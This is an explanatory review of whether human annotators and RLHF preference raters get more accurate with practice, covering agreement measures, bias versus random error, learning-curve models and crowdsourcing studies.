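# Whether human feedback improves over time: evidence on learning effects in human labelling and judgement

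## What would it mean for human feedback to improve?

In machine learning, human feedback means the judgements people make about data, or about a model's outputs, so that a model can learn from them. A person may label an item (for example, as offensive or not offensive), give it a score, or choose the better of two answers. The people who make these judgements are called raters or, in much of the research literature, annotators.

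Labels usually enter training directly, as the answers that a model learns to reproduce. Comparisons are used less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers generally reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They then fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output, by adjusting its scores until the answers that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People never see most of these outputs, so systematic errors in the comparisons can affect far more than the answers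 that raters compared. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the final model may reproduce or even amplify such errors.

Collecting the judgements takes weeks or months, and people get better at many things with practice. In the theoretical paper *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) assume that the imperfection in a person's feedback decays as they keep interacting with a system. Testing this assumption requires defining "improve", which has several meanings, and in practice feedback can improve in one sense but not another.

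### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of judgements that match an independent standard of correctness. Such a standard exists for a sum but not for a choice between two poems. Even where a right answer exists, a comparison may not reveal it. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need only be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) also point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that nobody would need raters if the truth were available for every item. Most projects therefore measure agreement instead.

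Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. Given how often each person uses each category, they would agree on 54 by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when one category dominates. If 95% of items are statements, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree about 90% of the time.

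Intra-rater agreement is how often a rater gives the same item the same judgement on two occasions. Few researchers measure it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported it. They then asked crowdworkers to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart, on four language tasks. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while any two workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Both figures are probably lower than they would be for labelling in general, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

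Neither kind of agreement measures accuracy. Suppose two raters each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no items right and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 68 items: 64 that both get right and 4 that both get wrong. They then discuss the hard cases and adopt a common rule that is wrong for 20 items. Each rater still gets 80 right, but their agreement has risen from 68% to 100%, and a project manager who tracks only agreement would think the labels had improved. If the rule were wrong for 30 items, agreement would still reach 100% while accuracy fell to 70%. Artstein and Poesio make the same point with two witnesses who share a prejudice, and Harvey and colleagues make it with annotators who all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed, who had worked on annotation teams, mostly knew this but reported agreement anyway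 because they felt that outside readers would not accept the data without it.

Self-agreement has the same limit, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice perfectly. Low self-agreement doesn't always mean carelessness, either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert divided the texts in similar places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but named the segments quite differently (0.17 to 0.29), despite having devised the naming scheme. One person and three myths are little evidence about raters in general, but the case illustrates how a rater can be consistent in one part of a judgement and inconsistent in another when neither part has a correct answer.

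### Random error and bias

A wrong judgement can come from random error, which varies from one occasion to the next, or from bias, which pushes in the same direction every time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with raters who check factual claims twice. One rater marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true once and false the next time, perhaps from tiredness. Another, who lacks medical knowledge, marks a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures as false both times, and so has perfect intra-rater agreement on that item despite being wrong. Chew and colleagues add a third source of error, the difficulty of the item itself, which can lead even careful, well-informed people to make mistakes.

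The distinction matters because collecting more labels can correct for independent errors but not for a shared bias. Suppose three raters are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no items. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they share a bias and err on the same items, the vote is right 80% of the time, and adding more raters with the same bias would not improve it.

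A repeat-labelling study can reveal only the random part of a rater's error. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) found that raters in a hate speech experiment repeated their own label 74.5% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 20% to 91.6%. A rater who slips at random on 15% of items in each round would repeat their own label at that average rate, since 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The same rater might also have a consistently mistaken idea of what counts as hateful, which further repeats would not reveal.

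For comparisons, the standard way to write random error down is the Bradley–Terry model. Let u(a) and u(b) be the values of two answers. Then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

The factor β is the choice sharpness, which many papers call the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows the rater makes fewer random errors and chooses the better answer more reliably. Each person can have their own β, as in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025).

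Bias shifts the values themselves, which Cheng and colleagues represent by adding a term to the difference u(a) − u(b). Suppose answer a is better than answer b by 1, but b is longer, and the rater credits its length with an extra 1.5. The rater then behaves as if b were better by 0.5.

| Choice sharpness β | Chance of choosing the better answer, no bias | The same, with a bias of 1.5 towards the worse answer |
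|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% |

The right-hand column matters for claims about practice because a rater who becomes more careful and consistent but keeps the bias gets *less* accurate on pairs like this one.

Learning could change either a rater's bias or their randomness. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a learning person's estimates of value converge on the true values while β stays fixed, so bias fades but some randomness remains permanently. Alternatively, a rater could become more attentive, which would raise β, while their estimates of value stay the same. These two kinds of learning predict different data but are hard to tell apart. Horter and colleagues observe that the most common practice, using a single fixed β, treats every departure from the true values as uniform random noise. A compromise is to estimate β and let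 a low value account for the bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) supports this for many known biases and finds that setting β too high is particularly harmful. The compromise is still an approximation, because when bias reverses the choice between two options, as in the table, no β of zero or more can bring the unbiased formula's probability of choosing the better option below 50%.

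β has a further awkward property. Double every value and halve β, and every probability in the model stays the same. For this reason, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), nobody can estimate β from comparisons alone without some outside calibration of the values. If raters' choices grow more decisive over a project, the raters may have sharpened, or the answers in each pair may have moved further apart. The reverse holds when pairs become harder to tell apart and agreement falls.

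### Three clocks

"Over time" is as vague as "improve", and can refer to three different periods. The shortest is a single session of minutes or hours, in which a rater may warm up and then tire. The next is the rater's whole time on the task, which may last weeks or years, and this is where learning in the ordinary sense would appear. The longest is the life of the project, during which the instructions, items and raters can all change.

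A rater's performance can improve over one timescale and decline over another. A rater may get slightly worse over the course of each afternoon and still be better in June than in March, so a study of one afternoon can't show whether raters improve over months. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran's experiment involves two timescales, since each round took under 30 minutes and the rounds were two to eight weeks apart.

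Improvement over the course of a project is the kind that developers see, and it is the hardest to interpret. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, as the buyer and vendor narrow down the goals and method, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. Later batches may well be better, but clearer instructions could explain that even if no rater became more skilled.

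### When the average rises and nobody has learned

A change in who does the rating can look just like learning. Suppose half the raters on a project are 90% accurate, half are 70% accurate, and all do the same amount of work, so the average is 80%. If the weaker half leaves, the average rises to 90%, even though no individual has changed. This selection effect can occur without anyone leaving. If the better half comes to do four-fifths of the work, the average over all judgements rises to 86%.

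Many projects deliberately remove weak raters. For *Ruddit* (2021), a dataset of Reddit comments scored for offensiveness, the researchers mixed in gold items, which have a known answer. They barred any worker whose accuracy on these fell below 70% and discarded all of that worker's annotations. This is sensible quality control, but the running average quality of all submitted annotations would tend to rise as weak raters dropped out.

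Selection can also hide learning. If ten raters improve from 80% to 85% and ten newcomers then join at 70%, the average drops to 77.5%. Something like this happened to agreement in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026). Exact agreement on whether an item expressed stigma was 0.62 among three experienced annotators, but fell to 0.39 in the next round, when the team had two returning annotators and one newcomer. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Most of the fall seems to come from the change of staff.

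### What a sound test needs

To measure whether people improve, a study can follow the same annotators and compare each one's work with their own earlier work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled the same texts before and after the main job, so any change in those labels comes from a change in the annotators. A difference between this month's workforce and last month's could instead come from a change in who is doing the work.

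To show whether raters improve, a study must keep the items comparable over time. If the easy items come first, a rater who is improving can appear to be getting worse. Random order deals with this, and so do hidden repeats, which are items that return later without notice. The design in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeats pairs of responses after a delay, with the two responses in reverse order to guard against a habit of favouring one position. Some material already contains repeats. Medieval Latin documents are full of stock phrases, so the single annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026) met identical word sequences weeks or months apart. With no record of past decisions, the annotator analysed only two of them differently. This is good evidence that one person was consistent, though a second annotator might have made different choices throughout.

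Repeated items need a long enough gap between them, or they test the rater's memory. In Abercrombie and colleagues' review, most of the papers whose interval could be established had collected the repeat in the same session. The two papers that varied the gap found that consistency fell as it grew. A study of improvement should therefore keep the gap constant, because otherwise a longer gap will make it look as if the rater has got worse. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking consistency without repeats, by testing whether a rater who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Neither this check nor repeats would detect a consistent bias.

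Measuring a gain in accuracy requires gold items or some other outside standard. The items must resemble the real work and be hard enough to leave room for improvement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used pairs of identical responses as checks, and these received the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. Such items help identify inattentive raters, but they cannot be used to measure improvement because nearly everyone gets them right from the start.

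The number of gold items matters as well. If all raters are exactly 70% accurate and a rule removes anyone who gets fewer than seven out of ten right, about 35% of them will be removed by chance. Those who remain will have averaged 79% on those ten items but will average about 70% on the next ten, so their work will appear to have deteriorated. A fair comparison needs scores on items that weren't used to decide who stayed.

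Finally, a study has to account for people who drop out. In the hate speech experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues recruited 30 raters, of whom 28 completed both rounds, and analysed the 22 who passed every attention check. They report that agreement scores were comparable when all the raters were included. No such comparison can cover the two who never finished, or the 14 of 30 who dropped out of the four-task study in *Consistency is Key*, because nobody knows how they would have labelled the second time.

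## What shape do learning curves take?

A study that follows the same people over comparable items can plot each person's performance against their amount of practice. This plot is called a learning curve, and its shape shows how quickly a rater could improve and how much error would remain once improvement stopped.

### From nonsense syllables to a law of practice

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published some of the earliest learning curves in 1885. He memorised series of nonsense syllables, recorded his success over repeated attempts, and noticed that scores could fall or oscillate as well as rise. In the late 1890s Bryan and Harter found that people learning telegraphy improved quickly at first and more slowly later, sometimes with plateaus.

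In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that each time an aircraft maker doubled the total number of planes it had built, the labour needed for a new plane fell by 20%. If the first plane takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the hundredth about 227. Workers' growing skill explains only part of such a fall, because factories also standardise parts, buy better machines and redesign the product. Wright's curve is therefore more comparable to that of a whole annotation project, whose instructions and tools also change, than to that of a single rater.

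Psychologists found a similar pattern in how fast individuals work. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks ranging from motor skills to problem solving. In all 15, average response time followed a power function of practice (the mathematical form of Wright's rule) more closely than an exponential one, according to *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018). This "power law of practice" shaped many later theories of how people acquire skills.

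### Two formulas and a floor

Newell and Rosenbloom's law describes response times. Rewritten for a rater's error rate E after N items, the two competing formulas are:

Power: E(N) = A + B·N^(−α)

Exponential: E(N) = A + B·e^(−λN)

A is the error that remains however much the rater practises, B is the error that practice can remove, and α and λ determine how quickly practice removes it. Suppose A = 0.10, B = 0.20, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05. Both curves then start at about 30% error, and neither can go below 10%.

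| Items completed | Error, power curve | Error, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| 50 | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | 10.2% | 10.0% |

The power curve drops faster at first and stays lower until about item 36. It then slows so much that it takes 10,000 items to reach 10.2% error, which the exponential curve reaches after about 92. Each item on the exponential curve removes a constant share of the remaining removable error, here about 5%. On the power curve that share is roughly α/N, which is 5% at item 10 but only 0.5% at item 100 and 0.05% at item 1,000. This slowdown could be explained by several kinds of learning running at once, with the quick ones finishing early.

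Over a long job, the floor matters far more than the choice of formula. In 10,000 items, the exponential rater makes about 1,004 errors and the power-law rater about 1,040, and the floor accounts for 1,000 of each. Halving the floor would prevent 500 errors per rater, while switching the second rater to the exponential curve would prevent 36. The floor includes errors from uncorrected misreadings of the instructions and from items too ambiguous for anyone to label reliably. Cheng and colleagues assume that the imperfection in human feedback decays at a pace they summarise in the number ρ. If the floor includes a lasting bias, that imperfection decays only part of the way.

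Researchers seldom observe a floor directly. They usually estimate it by extending a fitted curve, and the estimate can depend heavily on the formula they choose. Evans and colleagues fitted an exponential curve and a power curve to one person's times for typing a complex sequence of keys. The exponential curve levelled off at a typical time of 1.71 seconds and the power curve at 0.11 seconds, which they call implausibly small. People who fit a power curve to raters' error rates might likewise expect an accuracy that the raters would never reach.

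Practice before a study begins also affects the learning curve it measures. Newell and Rosenbloom allowed for this by replacing N with N + P, where P is the amount of earlier practice. On the power curve above, a beginner's error falls from 30% to 12% over the first 100 items. A rater who had already rated 1,000 similar items would improve by about 0.03 percentage points over the next 100. A study that recruited only experienced raters could therefore find no improvement on a task where beginners improve a great deal.

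### What averaging hides

Newell and Rosenbloom averaged each data set over its participants before fitting the curves. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort objected in 2000 that averaging can produce an apparent power law even when each person learns exponentially. Suppose two raters start with the same removable error, and each item reduces what remains by 20% for one rater and 1% for the other. Their average removable error falls by 10.5% at the first item, 3.0% at the eleventh and 1.3% at the twenty-first, because by then nearly all the remaining error belongs to the slow learner. The average therefore shows the declining rate characteristic of a power law, even though each rater learns at a constant rate.

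The average error of many raters can follow a power curve exactly even when each rater learns exponentially. Suppose λ varies between people according to a gamma distribution, a standard skewed distribution, with shape α and scale 1. If α = 0.5, for example, most people learn slowly and a few learn very fast. The group's average error is A + B·(N + 1)^(−α), which is the power curve in the table shifted by one item.

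Heathcote and his co-authors avoided the problem by fitting a separate curve to each person and condition in 17 data sets, and the exponential won in most cases. The comparison still had two possible flaws. A more flexible formula can win by fitting noise, and a slow start counts heavily against the power curve, which is steepest at the very beginning. All three researchers joined Evans to analyse the same data again, using a criterion that estimates how well each formula would predict new observations. They also added a parameter τ for a delay before learning speeds up:

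E(N) = A + B·(τ + 1) / (τ + e^(λN))

At τ = 0 this is the ordinary exponential. At τ = 10, with the other values as before, error is still 28.9% after 10 items, so a test that stopped there would show almost no learning. Error then falls to 19.9% after 50 items and 11.4% after 100.

One of the exponential forms came out best in 15 of the 17 data sets, and the plain power curve in none. A power curve with a delay came out best in the other two, both from mental arithmetic, though one was close to a tie. Thirteen data sets supported some kind of delay.

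Evans and colleagues connect the slow start to a change in method. In one task, people check sums such as F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F, but after enough repetitions they remember the answer. Much of the improvement in these experiments may have come from remembering answers. Raters can rarely improve this way because they seldom see the same item twice, though they can memorise the guidelines.

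Even if individuals learn exponentially, a single curve may not describe their learning, because one person may learn at several speeds. In *Human learning*, Karl Newell (not Allen Newell), Mayer-Kress and Liu compare the power law with a sum of exponential curves with different time scales. A rater who warms up within minutes every morning and also learns slowly over months would have at least two time scales. A single curve fitted to all their work would hide the difference between these, much as an average hides the difference between two people.

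### Sudden change in individuals

The formulas so far all assume that people improve smoothly. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam challenged that assumption in 2004, arguing that smooth learning curves are a product of averaging. Using several sets of animal conditioning data, they plotted the running total of each animal's learned responses. On these plots, a constant response rate appears as a straight line, gradual learning as a slow bend, and a sudden change as a kink. The individual animals' plots contained abrupt changes of slope.

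*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* reports the same pattern in mice finding their way to water. The average curve was continuous, although each mouse improved quickly and at a different time. Harris's evidence is less clear-cut. He trained rats to approach a food dispenser and found that they often began responding late but then increased their responses fairly gradually. He could explain this by assuming that the tendency to respond grows smoothly from the start but affects behaviour only after it crosses a threshold.

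Sudden improvements by individual raters can average out to an exponential curve. Suppose every rater starts at 30% error and drops to 10% as soon as they understand a confusing rule. If each item gives a rater who doesn't yet understand the rule a 4.9% chance of doing so, the group's average error follows the exponential column of the table exactly. We therefore can't tell from a smooth group curve alone whether any of the raters learned gradually.

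Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, looked for sudden changes in 25,280 learning curves from people using the brain-training service Lumosity. Each curve covered one person's first 500 sessions on one of four tasks, such as spotting whether a symbol matched the previous one or listing words that begin with three given letters. A single power law fitted the average curve for every task almost perfectly. Individual curves fitted better when divided into pieces, most often two or three, each with its own power law. After measurement noise was subtracted, the pieces explained 90.7% of the variation, compared with 86.0% for a single power law.

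Performance dropped at 78% of the joins between pieces. But within 50 sessions, the new curve had overtaken the old one in more than 80% of cases. Donner and Hardy interpret the joins as changes of strategy, where a person adopts a method that is worse at first but better in the end. They inferred these strategies from the scores rather than observing them, but forgetting alone would explain the drop and not the later gain. If raters behave similarly, their accuracy on gold items could fall briefly just before it improves, and a rule that removes people at the first bad batch would lose some who were about to get better.

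The sample probably overstates how often people keep improving, since it includes only those who chose to do a task at least 500 times. People who had stopped making progress may have been more likely to quit. The study also complicates the case for exponential learning, because pieces with a power-law shape fitted slightly better than exponential ones (90.57% against 90.43% for formulas of equal complexity). That difference is tiny compared with the gain from dividing the curves into pieces, so the choice between the two formulas may matter less than decades of argument over it suggest.

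Even a formula with a delay can miss sudden changes. Evans and colleagues examined data from a further experiment on letter arithmetic, published by Rickard in 2004, and found sharp transitions in 71% of the practice series. In around half of all the series, people who had found the fast method still occasionally went back to the slow one. The delayed exponential described these data better than the other three formulas, but still not adequately. A rater who has understood a guideline might similarly lapse into an old habit, which would look like random error to anyone checking only a few labels.

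### Speed and accuracy

The classic law of practice concerns speed. Evans and colleagues analysed response times only from trials that people answered correctly. They note that errors tend to be rare in such experiments, especially late in practice, which suggests that accuracy improved too. But most of these tasks have a clear right answer, and the curves measure how long people took to reach it.

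Donner and Hardy's scores mix speed and accuracy. On three of their four tasks, the score depended on the number of correct answers in 45 seconds. Someone who answers 30 items with 90% accuracy gets 27 right. If they later answer 40 with 80% accuracy, they get 32 right, so their learning curve rises by almost a fifth even though their error rate has doubled.

Accuracy needs a slightly different formula because it is a proportion. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* points out that a plain power function can give impossible probabilities early in practice; for example, 0.5^(−0.1) is about 1.07. Adding 1 to the amount of practice keeps the result between 0 and 1, but the adjusted formula does not guarantee that accuracy will follow the same course as speed.

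The closest laboratory counterpart to labelling is category learning, in which people learn to sort items into groups. *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* compared a task that people could solve by finding a rule with one that required memorising the items. The average accuracy curves were nearly identical, but in the rule task individuals guessed at about chance level for many trials and then solved it suddenly, while accuracy in the memory task rose gradually. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* also cautions that averages can hide sudden learning, because when people discover a rule at different times, the average at each stage combines those who have it with those who don't.

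Labelling probably involves both sudden and gradual learning. A rater may suddenly grasp that the guidelines treat quoted insults differently from direct ones, but learn only slowly to recognise the insults of an unfamiliar online community. The experiment differs from ordinary rating in an important way, though, because its participants learned from rewards that depended on their choices. A rater who never finds out which labels were wrong could adopt a mistaken rule just as suddenly and keep it.

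Accuracy curves are also harder to measure than speed curves, because response time varies continuously while a label checked against a gold item is only right or wrong. If a rater's error rate is about 11%, an estimate from 100 gold items has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. After 100 items the two curves in the table are only 1.9 points apart, which is too small a gap to detect with one rater's results. Getting the standard error below 1 point would take roughly 1,000 gold items, and the rater might improve while working through them. Pooling many raters supplies enough data but brings back the averaging problem, unless the analysis fits individual curves jointly, as Evans and colleagues did for response times.

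Raters can get faster without getting better at judging. They learn where the buttons are and stop rereading the guidelines, which saves time without changing their labels. They may also decide sooner. Psychologists often model a choice as gathering evidence until there is enough for one answer. A rater who gathers evidence more efficiently can become both faster and more accurate, while one who settles for less evidence becomes faster but makes more mistakes. Both can save the same amount of time, so if crowd workers speed up during a job, we can't tell from speed alone which has happened.

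Shortcuts can widen the gap further. Suppose a rater takes 60 seconds to compare two answers and picks the better one 80% of the time. They then notice that the longer answer is usually better and start choosing by length, which takes 5 seconds. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, the rater is now twelve times as fast, but their error rate has risen from 20% to 30%.

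## Do annotators become more accurate as they label more?

Large labelling jobs are a direct way to test whether practice improves accuracy as well as speed, because some people work on them for months. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues followed workers on three such jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one job, workers described parts of an image in short phrases; in another, they wrote questions and answers about images; and in the third, they checked whether other people's question–answer pairs were right. The jobs ran for three to nine months and produced nearly nine million annotations.

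The analysis covers people who completed at least 100 tasks, each of which took three or four minutes and contained several annotations. There was no answer key for so much material, so the researchers used votes to judge correctness. A description or question–answer pair counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it, and a vote counted as correct if it matched the majority of the three votes.

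| Job | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues found that average accuracy fell by about one point on two jobs and rose by about one point on the third, though they had expected quality to fall as people tired or learned how little effort they could get away with. Individuals' accuracy changed by about 3 points on average, with some improving and others getting worse. If question writers' starting and final accuracy were each measured on about 140 question–answer pairs (ten tasks' worth), chance alone would produce changes that large.

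The checkers' speed improved far more than their accuracy, which barely changed. Checking a pair took 4.5 seconds at first and under 3.4 seconds by the end, a drop of about 25%, and the times followed the power-law curve familiar from other practised tasks.

The accuracy figures also don't measure how varied or informative the writing is, which matters to buyers of data. Workers' phrasing became slightly more repetitive, as the share of unique two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. About 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers relied on stock sentences that fit almost any image. Such sentences count as accurate because they are usually true, even if they add little.

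### Could an improvement have gone unseen?

Comparing each worker's last tasks with their first ones rules out a change in who was working as the cause of any difference. But it leaves out everyone who stopped before 100 tasks, about 75% of the people who tried describing images and about 95% of those who tried the other two jobs. Some may have found the work hard and left when a little more practice would have helped.

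A worker's last recorded tasks also come just before they quit. If people quit when they lose interest, they may do these tasks worse than earlier ones, which could cancel out a real gain in accuracy.

Workers describing images had almost no room to improve, because their error rate started at 2.1%. The voters who judged the descriptions also made mistakes. Hata and colleagues checked 1,000 items by hand and disagreed with the majority vote on 1.8% of them, so a small improvement in the descriptions would be impossible to distinguish from voting errors.

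Workers in the other two jobs had room to improve by 11 or 12 points, but they could never have gained them all. Questions such as "why is the man angry?" often have no clear answer, so voters disagree however skilled the writer is. This disagreement is part of the floor, the error that practice cannot remove.

For the checking job, majority voting also shrinks any change in accuracy. The majority of three presumably included the worker's own vote, so a worker could be marked wrong only when the other two agreed with each other and not with them. If all three have accuracy p and make independent errors, a worker matches the majority with probability

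1 − p(1 − p)

An increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% would therefore raise the match rate only from 84% to 91%. The observed rise from 88.1% to 89.0% corresponds to an increase in accuracy from about 86.2% to 87.4%. A worker who clicked at random would still match the majority about 61% of the time if the other two workers were each 88% accurate.

The vote-based standard also seems to have stayed steady, with voters becoming neither stricter nor more lenient. Six months after the original collection, the researchers sent 15,000 items to new workers, whose majority decisions matched the old ones 99.3% of the time. A majority vote would still miss any error that most workers share, but most of the judgements were about plain facts in pictures, and the hand check suggests that such errors were rare.

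These weaknesses could hide a gain of a point or two, but they are very unlikely to hide a large one among the people who stayed. Those people did a median of 220 question-writing tasks and 181 checking tasks.

However, workers may have learned something at the very beginning. Hata and colleagues predicted how accurate question writers would be in the final tenth of their tasks, using only people who had done at least 200. Guessing the overall average for everyone gave a typical error of 6.9 points. Using each person's own average on their first five tasks cut this to 3.4 points. An S-shaped curve did slightly worse with five tasks, but with 200 its error was 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 for the simple average. Part of that advantage may be artificial, because the first 200 tasks can include some of the final tenth (about half of it for someone who did 210 tasks).

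The researchers chose the S-shaped curve because many workers improved briefly over the first few tasks and then levelled off. Five question-writing tasks contain 70 question–answer pairs, which is enough practice for most of the improvement on a steep learning curve. Averages from the start and end of a record of hundreds of tasks could easily miss this early improvement. A project manager could miss it too, because mistakes in a worker's first 70 pairs make little difference if the worker goes on to write 3,000.

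### When weak workers leave

Accuracy might also stay level because people do just enough to have their work accepted. To test this, Hata and colleagues hired 1,134 workers to check image descriptions, with three gold items among the 58 questions in each task. Some workers had a task rejected if they scored below 96% on their last 30 gold items, and others only if they scored below 70%. In each group, half could see their score and the threshold, while the rest learned only whether their work had passed.

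The threshold made no significant difference to accuracy, which averaged between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four conditions, but it did affect who kept working. Of the 267 workers who faced the strict threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped after dropping below it. With the lenient threshold, nearly everyone who dropped below it continued.

Some of the people who left may have been unlucky rather than weak, because the strict threshold allowed only one mistake in 30 gold items. The gold items were also deliberately easy. For example, one paired the description "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Performance on such items depends mostly on attention, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether stricter standards would make people better at hard judgements.

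### Comparing different people

Since weaker workers can leave early, the people who do the most work may be better than average even if they have learned nothing from practice. In *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) asked 145 Mechanical Turk workers to highlight every disease named in summaries of medical papers. They compared the highlights with an expert-made answer key and gave each worker an F score, with a maximum of 1, which combines the share of their highlights that were right with the share of the diseases they found.

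The average was 0.764 for all workers, 0.767 for those who did more than ten summaries and 0.791 for those who did at least a hundred. Good and colleagues report a weak positive correlation between quantity and quality. They also cite a 2012 study by Burger in which people who had checked more than 100 links between genes and mutations performed better.

The pattern looks less like learning when the annotators are split into groups that don't overlap. The published averages imply that the 65 people who did ten summaries or fewer scored about 0.76, as did the 57 who did between 11 and about 100. The whole difference comes from the 23 people who did the most. If practice were responsible, the middle group should have scored higher than the group that did the fewest. The gap for the top group is also small enough that, with only 23 people, it could be due to chance.

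A better test would compare the prolific workers with everyone else on only their first ten summaries. If the prolific workers were already more accurate, they had started out better. If they were level at first and pulled ahead later, they had probably learned. Even then, the improvement would reflect feedback as well as practice, because every worker saw corrections on four training summaries and on about one in ten of the rest.

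In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) had 674 workers mark which of 157 activities appeared in short videos. The researchers noticed that the quality of the work rose as workers became familiar with the tasks, but gave no figures. They were also barring poor workers during the study, so this rise too could be a selection effect.

Changes in recruitment can also lower quality. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) trained crowdworkers to spot when a news interviewer was paraphrasing a guest. They recruited workers for one part of the dataset in batches on six different days. Those who joined later took longer over the training and passed fewer of its quality checks. All of them were new to the task, so practice and fatigue can't explain the difference. Wegmann and colleagues could not explain it, but perhaps the keenest workers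 had signed up first. For later parts of the dataset, they recruited everyone at once.

### A task with more to learn

Most adults can already recognise a zebra in a picture, but recognising manipulation is harder. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* followed 25 people who spent four weeks labelling it in AI-generated texts. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the other fifteen were teenagers, parents and teachers. The texts, mostly dialogues, showed someone trying to influence a young person. The annotators marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery or guilt, appeared in each text, and described the influencer's intentions and the possible consequences.

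Each annotator labelled 30 texts in the first week, 174 or 175 others in the main job over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week. Together, the annotators labelled 150 different texts both before and after the main job.

| Measure | First round | Repeat round |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Average minutes per text | 6.56 | 5.86 |
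| Certainty, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |

The agreement scores are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Here it also gives partial credit when two annotators' lists of techniques overlap. Across all 25 annotators, alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These scores stayed nearly constant even though annotators changed many of their labels. They assigned almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816) but kept only about 65% of their original ones. They kept 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face", in which a person makes an excessive request to prepare the way for a smaller one, but only 41% for "liking", which they often replaced with "labeling". The researchers interpret such swaps as a move from vague impressions to more precise categories. That is plausible,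 but the same pattern would appear if annotators had started to overuse "labeling".

The clearest change was in the written answers. Experts listed an average of 2.28 consequences per text in the first round and 3.27 in the second, while non-experts went from 2.45 to 2.51. Experts also listed more intentions and reactions. The researchers had a language model compare each pair of answers, without indicating which came first, and then checked the results. The later descriptions of consequences were more detailed in 55% of cases and less detailed in 32%. Experts may well have learned to notice more, but a longer list can also contain more mistakes, and the comparison doesn't show whether the added consequences were likely.

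The study had no gold labels, as the researchers acknowledge, so it could not measure accuracy. A partial check may be possible. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset's developers told a language model which technique to put into nearly every text. Someone could count how often annotators found the intended technique in each round. This would not settle whether a full list was correct, because the model sometimes added other techniques and people later edited many of the texts, but it would provide a standard that didn't depend on the annotators. The released dataset also has gold labels for the techniques, which could serve the same purpose if they are independent of the annotators' answers.

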